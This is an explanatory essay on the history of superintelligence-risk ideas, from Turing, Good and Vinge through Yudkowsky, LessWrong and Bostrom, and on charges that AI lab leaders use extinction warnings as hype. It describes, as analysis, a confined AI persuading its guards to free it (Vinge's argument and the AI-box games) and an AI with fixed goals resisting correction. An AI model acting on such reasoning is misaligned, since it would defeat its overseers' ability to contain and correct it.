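# Did AI lab founders believe in superintelligence risk from the start, and why did rationalists and effective altruists take it up early?

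## The dispute and the terms it uses

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In May 2023 all three men signed a one-sentence public statement, reprinted in Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Few industries talk about their own products this way, and many people have concluded that AI executives made up the danger to promote what they sell.

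The usual reply is that the idea is older than the companies. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, argues this in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, drawing largely on her memories of people who worried about AI in 2009. David Krueger, an AI researcher, also told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the concerns "go back decades", though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate them to hype a product (testimony on openparliament.ca).

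The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) quotes him insisting that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the odds of extinction within ten years above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many readers saw Hubinger's post as either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Anthropic was then weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

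The dispute rests on two historical questions. The first is what the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic believed about the danger of superintelligence, and when. The second is why two small communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, took up the subject years before most academics, officials or engineers did.

The rationalists are a loose movement that grew up around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose readers wanted to reason better and often argued about AI. Their best-known writer is Eliezer Yudkowsky. New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin* treats his following as a niche online subculture but does not dismiss him for it.

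Effective altruists, who began to organise in about 2009, use evidence and argument to try to find where money and work do the most good. Many came to hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. On that view, even a small chance of extinction matters a great deal.

### Four versions of the charge

People who doubt the companies' good faith are making at least four different accusations.

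- Hype: talk of extinction makes the product look powerful to customers and investors, which Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online-teaching company Coursera, described as "an effective tactic" in remarks that NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reports.
- Distraction: a catastrophe in the future draws attention away from harm in the present, such as the environmental destruction and labour exploitation that the linguist Emily Bender lists in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).
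- Regulatory capture: companies that have spent billions on their models frighten governments into writing rules that protect them from competitors, and Ng thinks the main target is models that anybody can download free.
- Recruitment: a mission to save humanity from a dangerous technology attracts talented staff who might otherwise refuse to work on it, a motive that one reader raised in a comment under Grace's post.

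These accusations depend on different assumptions. Regulatory capture benefits a company only if the rules it asked for burden its competitors more than itself. Recruitment works only if the recruits believe the story, and it probably works better if the founder does too. A company could gain from distraction whether or not anybody finds its product impressive.

None of the four requires the speaker to be lying. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", and that it may help sell the product even if the speaker doesn't intend it to. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues more harshly that insiders who warn of extinction are in effect announcing how important their own work is and how much money it deserves. In another comment under Grace's post, a reader thinks that obviously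 nobody "invented" AI risk for marketing, but that it is harder to rule out that someone is "using" it that way.

The history of the idea disproves the claim that AI labs invented it, but not the claim that they use it for their own ends. Scott Alexander, a rationalist blogger, goes further in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and calls the hype, distraction and capture stories all "clearly false", partly because the founders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Those early warnings are good evidence of where the founders' views came from, but weaker evidence of why they repeat those views to investors now.

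Self-selection may also explain why the heads of the leading labs so often talk about risk. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely than others to start an AI company, and also more likely to think the transformation could go badly. Founders would then have held both beliefs before anyone had a product to advertise.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but there is little agreement on a more precise definition. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hassabis has spoken of a system able to do pretty much any cognitive task that people can do. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score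 AI systems from 0 to 100% on batteries of tests that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) compares several such definitions and rejects them, on the grounds that human thinking is not general to begin with and that a definition needs to be measurable. These differences make the historical record harder to interpret, because two founders who both expected AGI may have had different machines in mind, one that does most paid jobs better than people and one that can match a person across the whole range of thought.

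Superintelligence has a steadier meaning, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set early. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. He left open what it runs on (one computer, a network of them, even cultured brain tissue) and whether it is conscious. But he ruled out companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In 2015 Altman called the same thing "superhuman machine intelligence".

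Bostrom's paper argues that such an intellect might arrive within the first third of this century. His argument that it could be dangerous is separate, and he made it at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) summarizes the book's thesis as a claim that such an intellect might pose a greater danger than any previous technology, including nuclear weapons. A person can accept the forecast without worrying about the danger, so an early remark that machines will one day outthink people doesn't prove that the speaker was afraid of them.

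The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that AI able to improve AI would set off rapid, self-reinforcing progress. The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1966), who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thus briefly raised the worry about control more than forty years before DeepMind was founded.

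Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends largely on how hard each round of improvement is. If every gain makes the next one easier, progress accelerates; if the easy improvements run out first, progress slows and there is no explosion. Good's definition does not settle which would happen. OpenAI and Anthropic now pursue recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, as a research goal, but the newsletter Big Technology stresses that they have not achieved it and that it is not inevitable.

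Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. In the early 2000s the usual phrase was "Friendly AI", which still appears in an Alignment Forum entry on superintelligence by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made alignment the centre of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), he argued there that the main challenge of advanced AI is matching machine objectives to human values, not intelligence itself. The same paper argues that people could also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. Founders who talked about "safety" might have meant either of these problems, or something much more ordinary, like a system that breaks down.

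An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. This also includes a future in which people survive but never again decide anything important. Alexander cites a survey of AI researchers that uses similar wording in a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

### What it would mean to have known

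Both sides often say that the founders "knew" about the risk. This could mean that they had heard the argument, believed it, or acted on it, and people often do one of these without the others.

Knowing the argument for AI risk, believing it and acting on it are different things. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both now campaign about the danger. He almost certainly knows their argument, but he says he isn't worried. An engineer may put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still spend the day making a chatbot faster. A company may pay for a safety team because its customers expect one, whatever its directors privately think. Belief also comes in degrees. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen, so saying that a founder believed AI might kill us is very different from saying he believed it would.

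Saying that the founders "knew" of the danger also assumes that the danger is real, since nobody can know something false. Informed people disagree about whether it is. Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Ng calls the idea ridiculous and compares AI with aviation, where engineers made aircraft safer by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. Big Technology regards all such percentages as guesswork. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes loss of control in its survey of risks, and cautions that while some of the risks it covers are already causing documented harm, others "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise".

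Old emails and blog posts can show what a founder believed about superintelligence risk, but not whether the risk is real. People on opposite sides of the argument about risk agree that these are separate questions. The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the extinction scenario in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, but his conversations with sources close to the companies have persuaded him that a real commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think the danger is extreme, ask readers of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to judge it without considering the executives' motives. On the book's website, *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* responds to the charge that these leaders are also trying to raise investment. Their answer is that chief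 executives' schemes have no bearing on what smart machines would do.

### Weighing the evidence

How much should a warning count as evidence that the speaker believes it? That depends on a ratio:

P(he says it, if he believes it) / P(he says it, if he does not)

If a warning helps sell the product, a chief executive might give it whether or not he believes it, so the ratio is close to 1 and the listener learns almost nothing. The ratio is high when the speaker gains nothing, because an unbeliever then has little reason to give the warning. A stake here means any money, office or standing that the speaker gains or loses by what he says about AI.

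The best evidence of belief is therefore what people said before they had a stake, though even that is rarely free of self-interest. Someone who published a blog post ten months before starting an AI company may already have had the company in mind. The stake can also be status as well as money, since people whose friends admire worrying about AI can gain standing by worrying about it.

A private email does not have to impress the public, but it may still have to impress the colleague who receives it, who could be a potential donor or co-founder. Private papers usually become public through lawsuits, leaks and reporters, so somebody has chosen which ones the public sees.

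A costly act is something a person does for a stated belief at a real loss of money, speed or power. People do not usually throw money away to keep up a pretence, so a costly act shows how much someone wanted something. It does not rank higher as evidence because it does not show what he wanted. A founder who leaves one lab to start another may be acting out of fear, ambition or a quarrel with his boss. The loss can also be smaller than it looks. Big Technology notes that people who leave AI companies to speak out may get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs, and adds, fairly, that this does not make their warnings wrong.

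Public statements by people with a stake are the weakest evidence of what they believe, though how weak is disputed. If warnings attract investment, they show almost nothing about belief. Big Technology argues that warnings instead hurt the companies, because frightened politicians may halt data centre construction just when the companies need growth to justify their valuations. On that view, a chief executive who warns of extinction is speaking against his own interest, so his words should carry more weight.

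Early statements can show what a founder believed at the time, but not why he talks about the risk now. If a founder wrote in 2010, with nothing to gain, that he was afraid of superintelligence, he did not make up the fear for a company that did not yet exist. But when he mentions it to a senator or a shareholder in 2026, he may no longer believe it, or he may believe it as firmly as ever and also have noticed that it appeals to investors. Judging his current motives requires current evidence. Likewise, a founder who profits from a warning today may have been sincere when he gave it fifteen years ago.

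The first organisation in the table below was founded ten years before the first of the companies, which refutes the claim that the companies invented the idea of superintelligence risk. The dates do not show that any particular founder had heard the argument, which would require some record of contact.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and two backers set up the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
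| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University |
| 2009 | LessWrong opens; Toby Ord and William MacAskill start Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity |
| 2010 | Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London |
| 2015 | Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI as a non-profit |
| 2021 | Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
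| 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and hundreds of others sign the extinction statement |
| 2026 | Amodei and other leading figures at the labs call for slower AI development |

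## The Singularity Institute and LessWrong, 1996–2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when he and two backers set up the Singularity Institute in 2000. The institute later became known for warning that superintelligence could be dangerous. Mathematicians who had worked on early computers first raised this fear around 1950.

### From Turing to Vinge

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the subject on BBC radio in 1951. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a talk in which Turing reasoned that a machine able to think might think better than people do. Even if people could keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they would feel humbled. He was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for The '51 Society, a Manchester discussion programme. He predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip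 "our feeble powers" and said that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He did not explain how or why the machines would do so.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), came closer to an explanation in a 1960 article in *Science*. He pointed out that a machine may ruin its makers by doing exactly what they asked, if they asked for the wrong thing and could not stop it in time. He concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmers' intentions. Wiener and I. J. Good might have answered that this misses the point, because the machine Wiener described needs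 no will to do damage.

Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war. In the mid-1960s he argued for an intelligence explosion, which he treated as beyond question. His argument assumes that a machine that designs better than people do could design something better than itself. This step is weaker than it looks, because a better designer might only produce the same machine more quickly or cheaply, and then run into the same obstacle that stopped the people.

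Good also wanted an ultraintelligent machine to be built. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that writers who quote Good's argument usually leave out the paper's first sentence, in which Good claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat attributes this view to Good's belief that the nuclear arms race, pollution and war were too hard for people to solve unaided, and to his memory of how computers had helped defeat Germany. The idea also drew on Good's technical work. In 1960 IBM asked him to assess the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and he came away thinking that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

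Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for thirty years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion and was no longer hopeful. In autobiographical notes from 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction", because competition between countries would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

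Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought Good's paper had passed over the most disturbing consequences. At a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point.

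Vinge's main contribution to the later argument about risk was his case against confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed locking up a superhuman machine and using only its answers. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would live through a year in about half a minute of the jailers' time, and could surely work out some helpful advice that would also happen to set him free. Vinge called an ordinary mind running fast, like the prisoner's, "weak superhumanity". He expected a mind that was better in kind to be much harder to hold, since a dog's mind running fast for a thousand years would still not have a human insight. He also thought that building rules into the machine's mind would not work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour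 whoever left them out.

He listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result, and thought it might not be the worst. He also said that if engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex systems, hardware would level off in the early 2000s and there would be no runaway, which would count against his view.

### The Extropians

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. They ran an email list from the early 1990s, and several people who later shaped the debate on AI risk posted to it, including Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. In September 1998, members spent two weeks discussing Vinge's Singularity. A selection of fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) gives a good idea of what members believed two years before the Singularity Institute was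 founded.

They agreed on very little. Vinge, whose replies Hanson relayed to the list, ranked the possible outcomes but called the ranking foolish. He thought a very hard takeoff (a sudden jump to superhuman intelligence) was most likely, with the intelligence spread over many small connected devices. His second most likely outcome was no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Hanson had been trying to get a specific claim about economic growth from Vinge and gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do. Damien Sullivan argued that companies were already superintelligent, since they make things like the Boeing 747 that no single person fully understands. Bostrom had excluded companies from his own definition of superintelligence the year before. Hal Finney, a programmer, drew a mildly hopeful lesson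 from the cliché that people would be to superhuman minds as insects are to people. Butterflies avoid large animals without understanding them, he reasoned, so we might predict at least that much about our successors.

Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen, was the most confident of them. He wrote that with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have a machine of superhuman scientific ability running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He said he believed the Singularity would happen "Because I, personally, think I can do it", though he allowed that others might do it too.

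Hanson thought that the nearest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth was one of Yudkowsky's, from a 1996 essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Now let computers as capable as the researchers take over the research. They still need two years of their own thinking time for the next doubling, but after each doubling they think twice as fast, so the calendar time halves:

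2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The speed goes to infinity after four years. Yudkowsky insisted that he meant this to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument, and that a real machine would get smarter as well as faster.

Hanson attacked the assumption behind the calculation, that progress speeds up in proportion to the thinking devoted to it. He pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching drop in the doubling time of computer hardware, and that nobody would expect hiring twice as many hardware engineers next year to halve it. Sullivan added that the loop in Yudkowsky's story already existed. Engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, which had produced exponential growth but no sign of an explosion. A reader in 1998 could fairly have found these replies stronger than the argument they answered, and Yudkowsky himself conceded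 that the scenario was not a plausible forecast.

None of the fifteen posts argues that a superintelligence might kill people. The writers disagreed about whether it would come, how fast, and whether anyone could understand it. Vinge had raised the possibility of human extinction in print five years earlier, so they almost certainly knew of it, but they were more interested in these other questions.

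### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

*Staring into the Singularity* was written by a teenager who wanted superintelligence immediately. About 150,000 people died every day, and he believed humanity's only duty was to make something smarter than itself and leave the remaining problems to it. The Singularity Institute grew out of this wish. Brian and Sabine Atkins funded it in 2000, and its founders aimed to speed up the development of AI.

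In a series of autobiographical posts in September 2008, including *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky explained why he had not feared superintelligence. He had believed that right and wrong are facts, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them as it would discover facts of physics, and that it would then do what was right. If no such facts existed, he thought, nothing mattered anyway, so he could ignore that case and conclude that the only possible mistake was moving too slowly.

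Yudkowsky's doubts began in about 2000, when he asked what an AI should do if there were no objective morality. At first he treated the question as a precaution, but by June 2001 he had written a book-length document about it, *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published. In it he rejected the film plot in which a machine resents its makers and rebels, because resentment and the love of power evolved in humans and a machine would not have them unless somebody put them there. The same reasoning applies to kindness, so he concluded that engineers would have to design benevolence into an AI deliberately, and should start before the machine was capable of making serious mistakes.

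Much of the document concerns what to do when the engineers get the design wrong. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat the goals its programmers gave it as an imperfect description of what they meant, so that it would have a reason to accept corrections. An AI that took its written goals as final would have a reason to resist, since changing its goals would stop it from achieving its current ones. He also proposed a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that found itself improving unexpectedly fast would pause until its makers had finished the work on its goals.

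*Creating Friendly AI* is still optimistic, and Yudkowsky later disowned most of it. Over the next two years or so, he gave up his remaining hope that a clever enough machine would work out its own morals, because he came to see a mind as an optimisation process, which searches possible actions for the ones most likely to bring about a particular outcome. A better search makes that outcome more likely, whatever it is. A stronger chess program, for instance, finds better moves, but its goal is still to win.

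The rest of the argument is that almost any goal, even making paperclips, is easier to reach with more energy, more raw material and nobody able to interfere. A superintelligence whose goal left people out would therefore have a reason to take what they need to live on, even if it did not dislike them. The Singularity Institute called this "Indifference, Not Malice" in its account of the danger. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 book chapter that a person is, to such a machine, "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

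A philosopher who thinks that moral truths would move any rational being to act can reject the argument at the start, as the young Yudkowsky would have done. Other people accept it and still aren't very worried. The argument gives a reason to think that intelligence alone won't make a machine benevolent, but it doesn't address how hard it is for engineers to make one benevolent, or whether they could try again if they failed.

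Yudkowsky argued about these things on SL4, a mailing list he had started for people who were ready to discuss the Singularity. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how futuristic an idea a person can accept without being shocked. Some members thought, as Drexler had, that people could keep a dangerous AI locked in a box. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to test this by playing the AI while a volunteer played its guard. They would type to each other for at least two hours, and the guard would win by not letting him out. The first two guards, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, were sure they would win, but both let him out. Yudkowsky never released the transcripts, and he later lost two of three further games played for higher stakes. The games are therefore weak evidence about whether people could contain a real AI, but they probably made Vinge's argument more vivid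 to the list's members than anything Vinge had written.

Yudkowsky had a lot to lose by changing his mind, which is evidence that he believed in the risk. He had staked his reputation and his backers' money on building superintelligence quickly. When he decided that this could kill everyone, the institute stopped trying to build it and turned to the question of how to make it safe. But a cynic could say that his new role was at least as flattering as the old one. In 1998 he thought he could personally bring about the Singularity, and a few years later he thought he might be one of the few people able to stop it from going wrong. His account of his own reasons also dates from 2008, when he had an audience and an institute that lived on donations. Both objections apply less to *Creating Friendly AI*, which dates from the middle of the change, when few people outside the mailing lists had heard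 of him. In it he argues himself out of a position that he had publicly held.

### The debate with Hanson

An AI with the wrong goals is much less dangerous if it is one of thousands and no more powerful than the others. Yudkowsky's argument that AI could cause extinction therefore depended on how fast AI would improve and whether one project would get far ahead of the rest. He and Hanson debated this for several weeks in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared at the time.

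Yudkowsky had already mocked Hanson's view in one of the 1998 posts, a parody of the King James Bible in which an economist foresees a Singularity that will advance at a "rapid but knowable pace, like all other revolutions". Hanson's position had changed little ten years later, and his forecast was extraordinary, though more cautious than Yudkowsky's. World growth had sped up abruptly twice before, with farming and with industry, and he thought a third jump likely, after which the economy might double every few weeks instead of every fifteen years or so. He expected the cause to be brain emulations, software copies of particular human brains, billions of which would take jobs, earn wages and compete with one another.

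Yudkowsky predicted that a single AI would go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours, and end up more capable than the rest of the world together, a scenario people called "foom". He argued that modest improvements to a brain can bring enormous gains, since human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. He also argued that scientists have always had to work with the brains evolution gave them, while an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the rewriting, which no earlier source of progress could do. He compared the result to Enrico Fermi's first atomic pile, in which little happened while each fission set off slightly less than one more on average, but the reaction kept growing once that number rose slightly above one.

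Hanson had worked on AI for about nine years before he became an economist, and had come to think that a capable mind consists mostly of a huge stock of knowledge and many modest tools. He did not believe that intelligence had a small core that one team could discover and keep to itself. No small team, he thought, could assemble all the knowledge and tools alone. It would buy parts from others, sell its own, lose staff to rivals and see its best ideas copied, as firms in other industries do. Similarly, Britain grew rich by industrialising first, but this did not make the rest of the world irrelevant.

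They also disagreed about method. Hanson thought that claims about growth should use concepts that economists had already tested against data, and he distrusted terms like "optimisation power" that Yudkowsky had made up for the purpose. Yudkowsky replied in effect that the data came from a world in which nobody had ever improved the human brain, so they could not settle what would happen when somebody did. Neither man could probably have satisfied the other with the evidence available in 2008, and when they debated again in person in 2011, neither changed his mind.

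Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and the most capable AI systems are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of data, an approach neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky emphasised. Several companies have stayed fairly close to one another in building these systems, as Hanson would have expected. But he did not argue that AI was harmless, and it is still unclear what happens once AI does most AI research.

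The disagreement affected the case for funding the Singularity Institute. If Yudkowsky was right, the goals of the first superintelligence would decide everything, and a dozen people working on those goals might matter more than any government. There was much less reason to donate if Hanson was right that laws, property and trade would matter more than those goals.

### Why he wrote about rationality

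Yudkowsky had spent years trying to explain the danger to people who, as he saw it, made the same few mistakes. They assumed a machine would have human motives, dismissed the subject because it sounded like science fiction, or settled on an answer first and looked for reasons afterwards. He came to think he would have to address these general faults of reasoning before he could persuade people about AI. He wrote two chapters of the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, one on the dangers of AI and the other on the cognitive biases that distort people's judgement of any catastrophe.

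From late 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, with long stretches of daily posts. These essays, which readers call the Sequences, cover probability, evolution, quantum physics, ethics and common reasoning errors among intelligent people. They frequently use AI as an example. In 2009 he moved them to LessWrong, a new site where readers could also publish.

In an early LessWrong post, *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, Yudkowsky wrote that the site had a barely hidden agenda: spreading rationality would help many causes whose case takes a little more rationality than usual to see. Anyone who knew he worked at the Singularity Institute could tell which cause was his. Yet for the site's first two months he asked members not to discuss AGI or the Singularity, because he wanted a community about reasoning and was afraid that his favourite subject would dominate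 it.

Yudkowsky was concerned about AI about eight years before the rationalist community grew up around him, which partly explains why rationalists worried about superintelligence so early. People who read several hundred of his essays in order to think more clearly were also reading someone who thought that AI might kill everyone, so it is difficult to say whether they came to share his concern through their own reasoning or through exposure to his views.

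### A small and divided following

The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and from 2006 held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, at first with Stanford University. Speakers included enthusiasts and sceptics as well as people who were worried, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* described the first Summit as a coming-out party for transhumanism. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, helped fund the conference and gave the institute more than $1 million over the years. The founders of DeepMind later used a Summit to get a meeting with him. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, went to meet him and became another important donor.

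Very few people worked on the danger or planned their lives around it. In 2008 Katja Grace, who was looking for the best way to use her life, tried to contact Yudkowsky to hear a better account of his plan. She then met a handful of worried people in the San Francisco Bay Area, one of whom argued hard that she should put AI ahead of climate change. In 2009 she stayed with them for a few months, still not very convinced, and spent much of the time arguing. She remembers about twenty of them in the South Bay, and many more who commented on the blogs. She was recalling this many years later and wants to show that the concern is old, but someone trying to exaggerate would have given a larger number. Two years after her visit, the institute's offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

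LessWrong was larger, and its members were less preoccupied with AI than outsiders tend to assume. *2011 Survey Results* covers 1,090 people, of whom only 43 worked in AI. Respondents most often chose a bioengineered pandemic as the possible catastrophe they feared most, with unfriendly AI second. A year later, AI ranked third among the disasters they thought most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100.

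| Catastrophe | Votes in 2011 | Votes in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Bioengineered pandemic | 194 | 272 |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 | 160 |
| Nuclear war | 151 | 155 |
| Environmental collapse | 145 | 171 |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 | 137 |
| Natural pandemic | 89 | 99 |
| Nanotechnology | 46 | 49 |
| Asteroid | 46 | 43 |

The wording of the 2012 question may have somewhat reduced the share of respondents who chose AI. The question covered only disasters before 2100, and the median respondent in 2011 expected the Singularity in 2080, which left only twenty years for an AI to cause one. A member could also think a pandemic was more likely to kill 90% of humanity but AI was more likely to kill everyone. Still, fewer than one in six respondents chose AI in either year, even though the best-known advocate of AI risk had founded the site.

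LessWrong's more committed members, however, were more likely to name AI as the greatest risk, and they expected the Singularity sooner. One reader found this by combining three measures of attachment to the site (how long people had been there, how much of the Sequences they had read, and how many votes their posts had earned) and comparing them with the answers of 822 respondents. A single survey cannot show whether the essays persuaded committed members or whether people who already worried about AI were more likely to stay and read.

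Members' donations are further evidence of this. In 2012 respondents reported giving an average of $309 a year to the Singularity Institute and its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills. But at least three-quarters of them gave nothing, and a few large donors accounted for nearly all of the money. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a professional charity evaluator, published a long critique of the institute. In December it sold its name and the Summit to Singularity University, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

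## Nick Bostrom, Oxford and the first effective altruists

Nick Bostrom brought the Extropians' subject into academic philosophy. He found their mailing list in 1996, as a graduate student in London, and a year later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was less libertarian and more academic than the Extropians. According to *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile (Khatchadourian, 2015), his advisers were baffled by his doctoral work on a probability argument about how long civilisation will last, and mostly left him alone.

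### The early papers

Bostrom's first paper on superintelligence, which appeared in 1998, is mostly about hardware. Bostrom estimated the processing power of the brain by multiplication:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second

The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated a figure a thousand times lower, 10¹⁴, from the computing power needed to do the retina's job. If the fastest computers kept doubling in speed every 12 to 18 months, they would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024. An IBM machine had passed Moravec's figure by 2005, but Bostrom saw no accompanying breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

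The danger takes up only a few sentences of that paper. Bostrom thought it was debatable whether programmers could guarantee that such a machine would stay harmless. He expected people to build it anyway, because profit, curiosity and ideology would probably defeat any attempt to ban it.

Four years later, Bostrom (2002) devoted a paper, *Existential Risks*, to human extinction. He sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover, and introduced the term "existential risk" for those that are worst on both counts. He argued that people have learned to handle earthquakes and epidemics by trial and error, which cannot work for a disaster that nobody survives. He then listed ways intelligent life might end suddenly, in rough order of probability. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the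 shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion, but AI was evidently not yet his main worry.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom discussed the problem of a machine's goals and cited Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. Like Yudkowsky, he thought a machine with a fixed goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips, would resist any attempt to change that goal. This is reassuring if the machine starts with a good goal, since somebody who truly cares about you does not choose to stop caring. Bostrom concluded that a great deal depends on the first goal. He assumed the designers would write it down explicitly, which nobody knows how to do with today's neural networks.

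Bostrom wanted a friendly superintelligence built "with great care, as soon as possible", because he feared nanotechnology more and thought such a system could protect people from it. I. J. Good had wanted one early for much the same reason. In 2003 the journal *Futures* published Bostrom's *When Machines Outsmart Humans* with a symposium of commentaries, so by then other academics were arguing with him in print.

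### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He estimated how many people the stars could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, first counting minds running on computers and then, more cautiously, ordinary human beings.

| | Minds on computers | Biological humans |
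|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People at any one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

The figure of 10²⁵ is the computing power that one star's energy might support (10⁴² operations a second) divided by what a human brain needs (10¹⁷). A century has about three billion seconds, so if a life lasts roughly a century, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion lives even on the cautious estimate.

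This looks like an argument for hurrying, and a much stronger one than the daily deaths that had made the young Yudkowsky impatient. But Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses a little of the future and extinction loses all of it. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A year's delay costs one billionth of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth one hundredth of it, which is as much as

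0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

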